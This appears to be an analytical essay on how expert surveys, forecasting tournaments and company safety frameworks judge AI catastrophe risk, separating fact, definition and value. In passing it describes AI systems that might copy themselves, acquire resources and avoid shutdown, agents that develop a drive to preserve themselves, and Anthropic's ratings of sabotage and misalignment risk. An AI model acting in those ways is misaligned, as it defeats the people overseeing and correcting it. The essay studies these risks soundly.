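O'Donovan and colleagues stress that only about 3% of researchers worried most about existential risk. They call this a "corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology".

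The 3.4% result does not necessarily contradict the AI Impacts result, because it is compatible with every researcher assigning extinction a 5% chance. Suppose 1,000 researchers all see a 5% chance of extinction this century and a 90% chance that criminals will do serious damage with AI this decade. If 34 of them worry most about extinction and the rest worry most about something more likely, sooner or easier to prevent, the result will be 3.4%. It would also be 3.4% if all 1,000 put the chance of extinction at one in a million and 34 of them still worried about it most.

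The AI Impacts survey shows that this happens in practice. Its respondents gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or something similar, and they ranked false information as their top concern, well above an AI catastrophe caused by badly set goals.

The UCL result counts against some stronger claims, such as that most researchers think AI will probably kill everyone. If they did, surely more than 3% would have mentioned it. The team intended to ask about priorities, so its main finding, that researchers have many different worries and none dominates, still stands.

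The 3% also depends on how the team drew its categories. AI Impacts combined extinction and disempowerment in one outcome, while UCL counted them separately. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. That total is an upper limit, because some answers fell into more than one category and many worries about control have nothing to do with catastrophe. "Malicious use" and "misuse" would also have been further ahead if the team had merged them.

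Researchers' forecasts also affect their worries. Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) was inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The survey didn't define AGI, so this comparison is hard to interpret. But it suggests that some researchers leave extinction off their list because they don't expect the technology that could cause it, and might add it if they did.

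In another UCL question, researchers judged whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier official survey. The public may expect worse outcomes, or it may care more about the same ones. In separate questions about harms and benefits, researchers and the public chose the same three leading harms (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime). They differed much more about benefits, with 36% of the public not thinking AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. So part of the gap seems to come from a disagreement about what people will gain.

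### UCL's case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys like AI Impacts' use the wrong kind of question. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone a good forecaster, and Grace and colleagues say much the same. Their respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every job only by 2116. Those two events are almost the same, so many of the answers must be badly wrong. Neither question is about whether the outcome would be good, so even a purely factual question can get an unreliable answer. Grace argues in the FAQ that governments have to guess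 about the future whatever they do, and that rough guesses from thousands of informed people are better than unstated guesses from whoever is in charge.

The complaint about uncertainty is less convincing because a probability expresses uncertainty, and AI Impacts published the spread of its answers as well as the medians. The open question didn't let researchers say how likely their greatest worry was. A headline with a single number does hide the spread, but this is also true of a headline that says 3%.

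Their strongest point is that a researcher who worries about hype or the loss of skills cannot express that in an answer about extinction. Tim van Erven, who took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Open questions are better for finding out which outcomes people care about. The Denver policymakers, for example, named their criteria before anyone rated a bullet. Probability questions are then needed to estimate how likely those outcomes are.

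### The price of a death on the MIT scale

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it asked experts for the probability of defined levels of harm. Between September and November 2025, the experts estimated these probabilities for 24 risks over the next five years. In the "business as usual" scenario, where companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

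The value judgements are in the definitions of the levels. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and these are its entries for three of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
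| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or lock-in |

An outcome counts as catastrophic if it crosses any one of the thresholds. If a million deaths and a $100 billion loss are equivalent, each death is worth $100,000. US agencies use a much higher figure, the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. It is usually above $10 million, about what the nuclear cost threshold implied. At $10 million per death, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, and a million deaths to a $10 trillion loss.

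The implied dollar value of a death also changes along the scale. If "casualties" means deaths, a harm becomes substantial at one death or $1 million and severe at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so a death is worth about $1 million at both points. At the top level, a death is worth about $100,000. Saeri and colleagues first tried a top threshold of $10 billion, which implied $10,000 a death, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change was sensible, but a loss of $50 billion now fits none of the levels.

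The levels are only broad bins, so two outcomes in the same bin aren't necessarily equal. But the study's headline result is the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of reaching the top bin, so where that bin starts matters a lot. An AI-designed virus that killed 900,000 people would be "severe", while AI-assisted fraud that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be "catastrophic".

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind was easiest to quantify. They describe 10% as a "descriptive reference level" and note that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. But they also write that many risk frameworks would consider such a probability "intolerable". They think a separate Delphi study would be needed to agree on a better scale.

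The experts' written comments show other differences in how they read the scale. One expert doubted that modest measures could keep the damage from discrimination below $20 billion a year. That rate comes to $100 billion over the five years, so this expert was probably adding up losses across the whole period. Someone who thought a single event had to cost $100 billion would have given a lower probability.

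Another expert asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works badly for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is a blood test that their insurance might not pay for, they may be no worse off with the formula. Experts who chose different baselines could give different probabilities while agreeing about what would happen to the patients.

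### Averages, responsibility and overreliance

To rank the risks, Saeri and colleagues scored the levels from 1 to 5 and calculated the mean. This assumes that each step up the scale is equally important. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. By the physical-harm definitions, the first causes at most 99 casualties, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million people.

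Ranking the risks by mean severity gives a different order from ranking them by chance of catastrophe. False information came fifth by mean severity, and experts gave it a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. The risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones was not in the top five, although experts gave it about a 17% chance. Both rankings are valid, but choosing between them means deciding how much worse a catastrophe is than a lesser harm, and the experts weren't asked about that.

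The responsibility rating combined capability, obligation and causal influence, and the comments suggest that experts emphasised different factors. One focused on capability, giving the people affected by AI a low rating because they lack the power to reduce the risk. Another focused on obligation, rating governments highly because protecting the public "ultimately falls on them". A third focused mostly on causal influence, considering cloud-computing and data providers highly responsible because many developers simply switch on the bias-detection tools those providers supply.

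A fourth respondent thought that users should bear more responsibility than developers, and compared AI to a knife, arguing that manufacturers held responsible for knife crime would end up making only blunt knives. That argument is a forecast about what would happen if the law blamed manufacturers.

The overall finding that developers of general-purpose AI and governments are the most responsible may hold despite this mixing, because both plausibly score highly on all three parts. Middle ratings are harder to interpret. A company that could do a lot but has no duty to act might get the same 3 as one that has a duty but few resources. Experts also agreed less about moderate ratings than about extreme ones, as one would expect if actors with moderate ratings scored high on some parts and low on others.

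The study also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. This may be partly because different people answered, as experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but could choose any risk as a concern. Saeri and colleagues also suggest the severity scale may not capture everything the experts cared about. Their definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale directly covers either.

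If non-specialists were overreacting to a familiar problem, a government should follow the severity ranking, but if the scale left out something important, the government should add it and ask again. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it had no question about why people were concerned.

### Four errors to look for

Mixed questions can mislead readers in four main ways:

- False agreement: people give the same answer for different reasons. Two experts may both give an AI developer 5 out of 5 for responsibility, one because it has the skills to fix the problem and the other because it ought to pay for the damage. They will disagree as soon as somebody proposes a liability law.
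- False disagreement: people who expect the same things give different answers. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but one of those tournaments required 800 million deaths where the MIT scale required one million. Some of the gap is probably a real disagreement about the future, but the headline figures can't show how much.
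- Wrong priorities: a ranking follows trade-offs that nobody chose deliberately. If the MIT scale had required a loss of $10 trillion to match a million deaths, risks that mainly cost money would probably have fallen down the list, even though no expert had changed her mind about what AI would do.
- Expert preferences reported as findings: a policy view borrows authority from the survey. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the Delphi study, says that "experts point to" stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Some experts did call for regulation in their comments, but the survey did not ask which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt. UCL did ask researchers for policy views, and only about one in four thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images.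 That is an accurate report of what researchers want, but it doesn't establish what the law should be.

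## How respondents' values and definitions shape their probabilities

A survey can avoid most of these errors by asking only for the probability of one precisely defined event, such as human extinction by 2100. That makes the question factual, but values can still affect the answers. A respondent may give a higher number because the event would be terrible, because it suits her to believe in the danger, or because she wants a government to act. Psychologists have studied some of these effects, mostly in non-experts and with risks unrelated to AI.

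### Do worse outcomes seem more likely?

*From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) challenged an assumption behind much of decision analysis, that people can judge how bad an outcome would be separately from how likely it is. Weber attributed many of the apparent links between the two judgments to asymmetric losses, meaning that underestimating a probability often has different consequences from overestimating it. If a colleague is hospitalized with meningitis, someone who underestimates their own risk may see a doctor too late, while someone who overestimates it only worries and has an unnecessary check-up.

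How far this should move an answer depends on how uncertain the respondent is. Suppose an expert thinks the right figure for a risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and each point of underestimation does four times as much harm as a point of overestimation. To minimise the expected harm from error, she should choose the figure that has a 4/(4 + 1) = 80% chance of being high enough, which is 8% rather than the midpoint of 5%. If her range were 4% to 6%, the same weighting would move her answer only from 5% to 5.6%.

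*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested whether the severity of an outcome affects how likely people think it is when everyone has the same evidence. Internet volunteers saw a grid of more than 2,000 coloured dots, each representing an apple tree. One group read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous fruit and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples there. The other group read that the fruit was only sour. Both groups estimated the chance of picking a bad apple at random from the same three grids, in which the bad trees made up less than 5%, half, and more than 90% of the orchard.

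The group that read about poison gave higher estimates. The effect recurred in an exact repeat and in a third experiment with new colours and proportions, but it was small. Severity accounted for 9%, 4% and 2% of the variation in people's average estimates in the three experiments, and the test statistics imply differences of roughly 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

Another experiment used only the poison story. Some people read that the farmer wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting his daughter. Others read that he could do nothing more to protect her. The first group's estimates were about three points higher on average. Harris also tried a story in which a plane had to drop a bomb and nobody could control exactly where it fell. In two experiments, people thought the bomb was no more likely to hit land when the land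 was a crowded city than when it was empty fields.

So severity seems to raise estimates only when a low estimate might lead someone to skip a precaution, as Weber's explanation predicts.

Studies of probability words have produced more contradictory results. Weber and Hilton found in 1990 that people attached higher numbers to words like "possible" when the outcome was severe, while Fischer and Jungermann found the opposite in 1996. Both results may reflect how people interpret the words more than how likely they think the outcome is. A doctor may say that an illness is "possible" to soften bad news, and a patient who knows this will give the word a higher number.

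Surveys about AI catastrophe resemble the story with the fence. The outcome is severe, respondents know that policymakers may use their answers, and there is far more uncertainty than with a grid of dots, so the effect could be larger. But the orchard experiments can't show how much the effect would change a very low estimate, because people had to answer in steps of five percentage points. An increase of three percentage points would quadruple a 1% estimate, though it would hardly matter for a 50% estimate.

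### Wishful and strategic answers

Someone engaged in motivated reasoning comes to believe what suits her, so she would bet on the number she gives. Someone who answers strategically would not, because she gives a number she does not believe, to influence what others do.

Laboratory evidence for wishful thinking is weaker than most people expect. In 1995 Bar-Hillel and Budescu examined about 1,300 probability judgements and found wishful thinking in only 30% of them. In a common experiment, people guess whether they will draw a marked card, and they say yes more often if the card wins them money. Later work by Windschitl and colleagues suggests that participants know the guess is optimistic and keep a realistic probability in mind.

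Belonging to a team may matter more. When Price divided people into two darts teams, each team gave its own players a better chance of winning a throw than the other team gave them. The AI debate also has teams, so this study may be a closer parallel than the card game, but loyalty in a darts game is poor evidence about how researchers form beliefs over many years.

AI experts on both sides have something at stake, because a developer's career may depend on AI being safe enough to sell and a safety researcher's career may depend on it being dangerous enough to study. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, while professional forecasters lose little by changing their minds. These stakes are a reason to check for bias,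 but they are not evidence of it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer some indirect evidence. In a forecasting tournament, the people most convinced that AI was dangerous made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views once they no longer risk an embarrassing score. But someone who honestly expected dangerous AI to arrive in 2040 would show the same pattern.

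The same people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts, an error the organisers could identify by comparing the guesses with the actual forecasts. But people who misjudge how worried others are may still be right about AI.

Neither result shows that AI experts state numbers they don't believe. Strategic answers are hard to detect in long-range forecasts because the forecasts won't be tested against an outcome before 2100, and nothing in an answer of 20% shows whether the respondent believes it or chose it for effect.

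### The persuasion tournament

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 80 "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts in various fields. Participants completed four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

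| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |

Four months of argument barely changed either side's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, or that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

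Answers to the short-term questions now offer some evidence about who was right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, which the institute scored in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

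The experts were clearly more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from air, and the experts were further off. The experts had expected faster change than the other group in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI.

People's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so we can't tell whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth just by trusting the forecasters who have scored best so far.

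### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive approach called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. They chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between the two groups is weak evidence of how much AI experts in general disagree.

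Both groups estimated the probability of the same event, an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. The definition covered both human extinction and a collapse that would keep the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
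| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Both groups read background material, held video calls and summarised each other's arguments well. So ignorance of the other side's case probably does not explain much of the gap.

The debate explained little of the small change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Another had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which the survey's definition of catastrophe excluded if enough people survived. His forecast therefore fell, although he may have been no more optimistic about the future.

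The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's views of the long-term risk. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether the testing organisation METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

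| | Forecast of catastrophe now | If testers find the abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of a little under 22 points, about 5% smaller than today's. If the testers found the abilities, the gap would grow. The expected convergence comes mostly from Yael becoming less worried if the testers found nothing.

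Questions about AI writing code or solving new mathematical problems did not help close the gap. Both groups already thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to surpass people at everything, whether it would develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard killing them would be, and how well society would respond. These are all factual questions, but very few will have answers by 2030.

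Participants also disagreed about what the evidence would mean, so a forecast of economic growth can't settle their dispute over the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought that world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, because it would reveal dangerously powerful AI. Eight thought it would make one less likely, because it would mean that people had learned to control the AI.

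### Which outcome, and by when

The gap is very different when the question covers more outcomes or a longer period. The last two rows of this table combine extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| AI causes | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Death of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
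| Any of the combined outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the combined outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as greater agreement about a broader set of risks, which is right if agreement means a smaller ratio. But broadening the outcome while keeping the 2100 deadline widened the gap in percentage points, and only the longer period narrowed it. The gap in points matters more for expected loss, because if two people assign the same loss to an outcome, their expected losses differ by that loss multiplied by the gap.

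The longer period brings the groups' estimates closer together because they expect a bad outcome at different times. The concerned group put 35% on a bad outcome before 2100 and 4% on the following nine centuries. The sceptics put 7.6% before 2100, 12% on the next century and 20% on the eight centuries after that. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this to happen in 2450. A government deciding what to do this decade would still get very different advice from the two groups.

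The two groups' totals were similar, at 40% and 30%, but they disagreed about which bad outcome to expect. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction before 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. But the sceptics thought it slightly more likely that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being in that period (4% against 2%). Putting extinction and widespread misery in one category is a value judgement, since someone who thinks extinction is far worse would want separate forecasts.

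### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. Most were academics, and the group made up about 10% of the people he contacted. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always turn off. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

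Field asked experts when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Those who wanted it soon agreed more strongly that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave this statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

People who want AGI may be persuading themselves that the off switch will work, which would be motivated reasoning. They could equally be reasoning sensibly, because anyone who trusts the off switch has less reason to delay AGI. Or colleagues may influence both answers. A survey that asks everyone only once can't distinguish these explanations.

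Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

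Two experiments count against Field's explanation. In the first, he gave the experts short readings about AI, three of which warned about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and still ended at a probability of 0.12%.

Some of the apparent disagreement in Field's survey also comes from the wording. About 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Someone who thinks the risk is 1%, and that the public believes it is 20%, could sensibly agree with both statements.

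### How much is fact, definition or value

In the adversarial collaboration, most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts seems to come from factual disagreement. Differences in definition can't explain much of it, because both groups forecast the same carefully defined event. Such differences could explain more of the spread in the AI Impacts survey, where respondents decided for themselves what counted as severe disempowerment. The factual explanation also fits the podcast debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed, where few of the root disagreements about existential risk were about values.

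Severity is also unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points. It moved estimates by at most five points in the orchard experiments, and everyone in the collaboration was forecasting the same terrible event. Severity could separate the groups only if the concerned participants thought extinction was much worse than the sceptics did, or were much more anxious about underestimating the risk. That is possible, since some people care a great deal about the generations who would never be born, but the reported forecasts don't measure how bad each group thought extinction would be.

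The sceptics' comments suggest that the groups may be closer on values than on probabilities. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone who held that view and was willing to exaggerate to influence policy would be unlikely to have given such low forecasts. So the comments are some evidence against strategic answers among the sceptics, though not among people who gave high numbers.

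How each group reasons is the hardest part to classify. The sceptics mostly started from the assumption that the world changes slowly and that extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, while the concerned participants thought that survival would require a long series of things to go right. If one person lists five things that must all go wrong and gives each a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, she gets a 0.1% risk. If another lists five things that must all go right and gives each a 95% chance, he gets a 23% risk. Both calculations are correct, and each person might find the other's individual numbers reasonable.

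Which starting point works better is partly a factual question, because researchers could check how often each kind of argument has led to accurate predictions. But a person may demand real-world demonstrations because she dislikes false alarms, or accept a theoretical argument because she fears missing a disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues could not say why the groups reasoned differently, but they mentioned professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes.

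This uncertainty makes it risky to combine the forecasts into a single number. The median of all 22 final forecasts is about 2.2%, just above the highest sceptic's forecast and just below the lowest concerned participant's. It falls there only because the organisers recruited 11 people from each side. With two more concerned participants, the median would have fallen within the concerned group's forecasts, and with two more sceptics, it would have been 2% or less.

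## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable

Even if the sceptics and the concerned forecasters had all agreed on 2%, someone would still have had to decide whether that was too high. A federal commission decides how much risk is acceptable for American reactors, and agriculture ministers decided this for European honey bees. The companies that build AI systems mostly decide for themselves. Governments have asked them to keep the risk tolerable or acceptable, but have largely left them to define those words.

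### From 10% to "intolerable"

Saeri and colleagues move from a forecast to a judgment about acceptable risk in a single sentence. Their experts thought most of the 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe over five years, a level they write would be "intolerable" under "many" frameworks for governing risk and would "likely" trigger mandatory mitigation. They cite two documents for this claim, both about American dams. By the end of the paper, they have changed "many" to "most". MIT's public summary refers to "most established" frameworks and omits "likely".

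The step assumes that a 10% chance of these harms is more than people should accept in return for AI's benefits, but nobody asked the experts whether it is. Saeri and colleagues seem to recognise this elsewhere, since they say their 10% reference level is "not an objective threshold".

The dam standards are far stricter than 10%. One of the two documents, from the US Bureau of Reclamation, sets a guideline of roughly 0.001 expected deaths a year for a dam, or one death every thousand years. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. If the catastrophe kills a million people, that is about 21,000 expected deaths a year, some 20 million times the guideline. Even if the experts had overestimated the risk by a factor of a million, it would still exceed the guideline, so the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters if the dam standard applies.

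The Bureau's guideline for dams may not apply to AI. The Bureau sets it for one dam at a time, and engineers can usually strengthen a dam without giving up the water. The experts' 10% covers everything that every AI company and user in the world might do in five years, and reducing it to the dam level might mean giving up most of what AI offers. But people exposed to AI might reasonably want a stricter limit than people who live below a public dam, because most of them have no say over the companies, while the people below the dam can vote for the government that runs it.

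Almost anyone would call a 10% chance of a million deaths intolerable. But on the study's severity scale, a loss of $100 billion with no deaths is also a catastrophe. That loss is about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, and a 10% chance of it has an expected cost of $10 billion, which the benefits of AI could easily exceed. A limit on deaths would not help decide whether that risk is acceptable.

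The choice of risk threshold matters even more once some precautions are in place. The experts also estimated the risks if companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

| Chance of catastrophe called intolerable | Risks at or above it, with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 15% | 0 |

A government that sets the limit at 15% could take no further action, while one that sets it at 5% would have to do more about every risk on the list. Saeri and colleagues also note that they did no cost-benefit analysis. The 10% limit puts a risk that is expensive to reduce from 12% to 11% ahead of one that is cheap to reduce from 9% to 1%, even though money may be better spent on the second.

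### What governments have asked for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it had chosen them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed that "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", should have input on the thresholds, but each company makes the final decision on its own.

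The companies promised to answer the value question, but the commitments contain no agreed answer. The commitments also allow a company to define its thresholds by what a model can do instead of by how much risk it creates. Governments at the same summit said they would work on proposals for their own thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris declaration contains no proposed thresholds.

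The European Union's AI Act bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For these, the Parliament and the member states made the value judgement themselves, in public. For "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't define an acceptable level. In practice the provider usually makes that judgement first, and a regulator may check it later.

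For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. The voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets out how to do this. A developer defines tiers of risk, mainly by the model's capabilities, and says which tiers would be unacceptable and why. It then decides whether to go ahead, allowing a safety margin for errors in its assessment.

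The margin is rightly applied to the decision and not to the estimate, but the developer also chooses its size and the criteria. The developer's decision is not final, because the European Commission can question the justification and has powers under the Act to restrict or recall a model. The Commission would still need its own standard to judge that a developer had accepted too much risk.

In SB 53, a law passed in 2025, California's legislature defined catastrophic risk but left the largest AI developers to decide how likely a catastrophe may be. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. These developers must publish how they assess such risks and what thresholds they use.

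### Capability findings and acceptance decisions

Most companies have answered these demands with capability thresholds, which make their frameworks look more factual than they are. Testers first find out whether a model can do something dangerous, but somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to carry on.

| Framework | Capability finding | Acceptance decision | Who decides |
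|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Can the model give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon? | Do the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm? | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Has the model reached a "critical capability level"? | Is the written case for its safety adequate? | A corporate governance body |

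An outside laboratory could check the first answer in each row. It could also measure how often the safeguards fail, but not whether that is often enough to matter. If 10,000 people each make one dangerous request and a filter stops 99% of them, 100 people get through. Whether that "sufficiently" minimises the risk depends on the factual question of how many of those 100 could go on to build a weapon, and on the value question of how many such people a company may help.

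OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If those two thresholds are treated as equivalent, one victim corresponds to roughly $100 million in damage. The same calculation gives $20 million for the California definition and $100,000 for the top level of the MIT scale. None of the three was meant to price a life, but a purely financial disaster counts for far more on the MIT scale than on OpenAI's.

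OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The level of risk it accepts therefore depends partly on what other companies do. A reasonable argument for this is that holding back achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available. But it also allows the least careful company to lower the standard for the others.

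Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to stop if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In a list of complaints reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says that version 3 of the policy abandons these unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

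A company can have good factual reasons to move a threshold, such as finding that the old one measured the wrong thing. But it has a conflict of interest, because it also builds the models that are approaching the threshold. International food regulators want someone other than the assessors to set such rules before an assessment begins, partly to prevent this kind of conflict.

### What "low" asserts and what it decides

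In Anthropic's risk reports, a single word can express both a forecast and a decision about whether the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four dangers Anthropic rated had become more severe since the previous report, and neither had risen above "low".

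As a factual claim, "low" means that a catastrophe of this kind is improbable with the models Anthropic had in July 2026, but how improbable is harder to say. The company argues, in part, that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader might take these to mean 1% and 70%, which gives a 0.3% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which gives a 4.5% chance, 15 times as high. Both readings are reasonable, and climate scientists use "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%.

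Calling the risk "low" also implies a judgment about whether it is acceptable. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a 0.3% chance means 3,000 expected deaths, and a nuclear regulator would not call that low. Somebody at Anthropic decided that the risk, whatever its size, belonged in a category that most readers take to mean "no need to stop". Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report has a separate section on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier of AI. An argument for accepting the risk belongs in that section, because a company can't justify even a small risk to other people without saying what they get for it.

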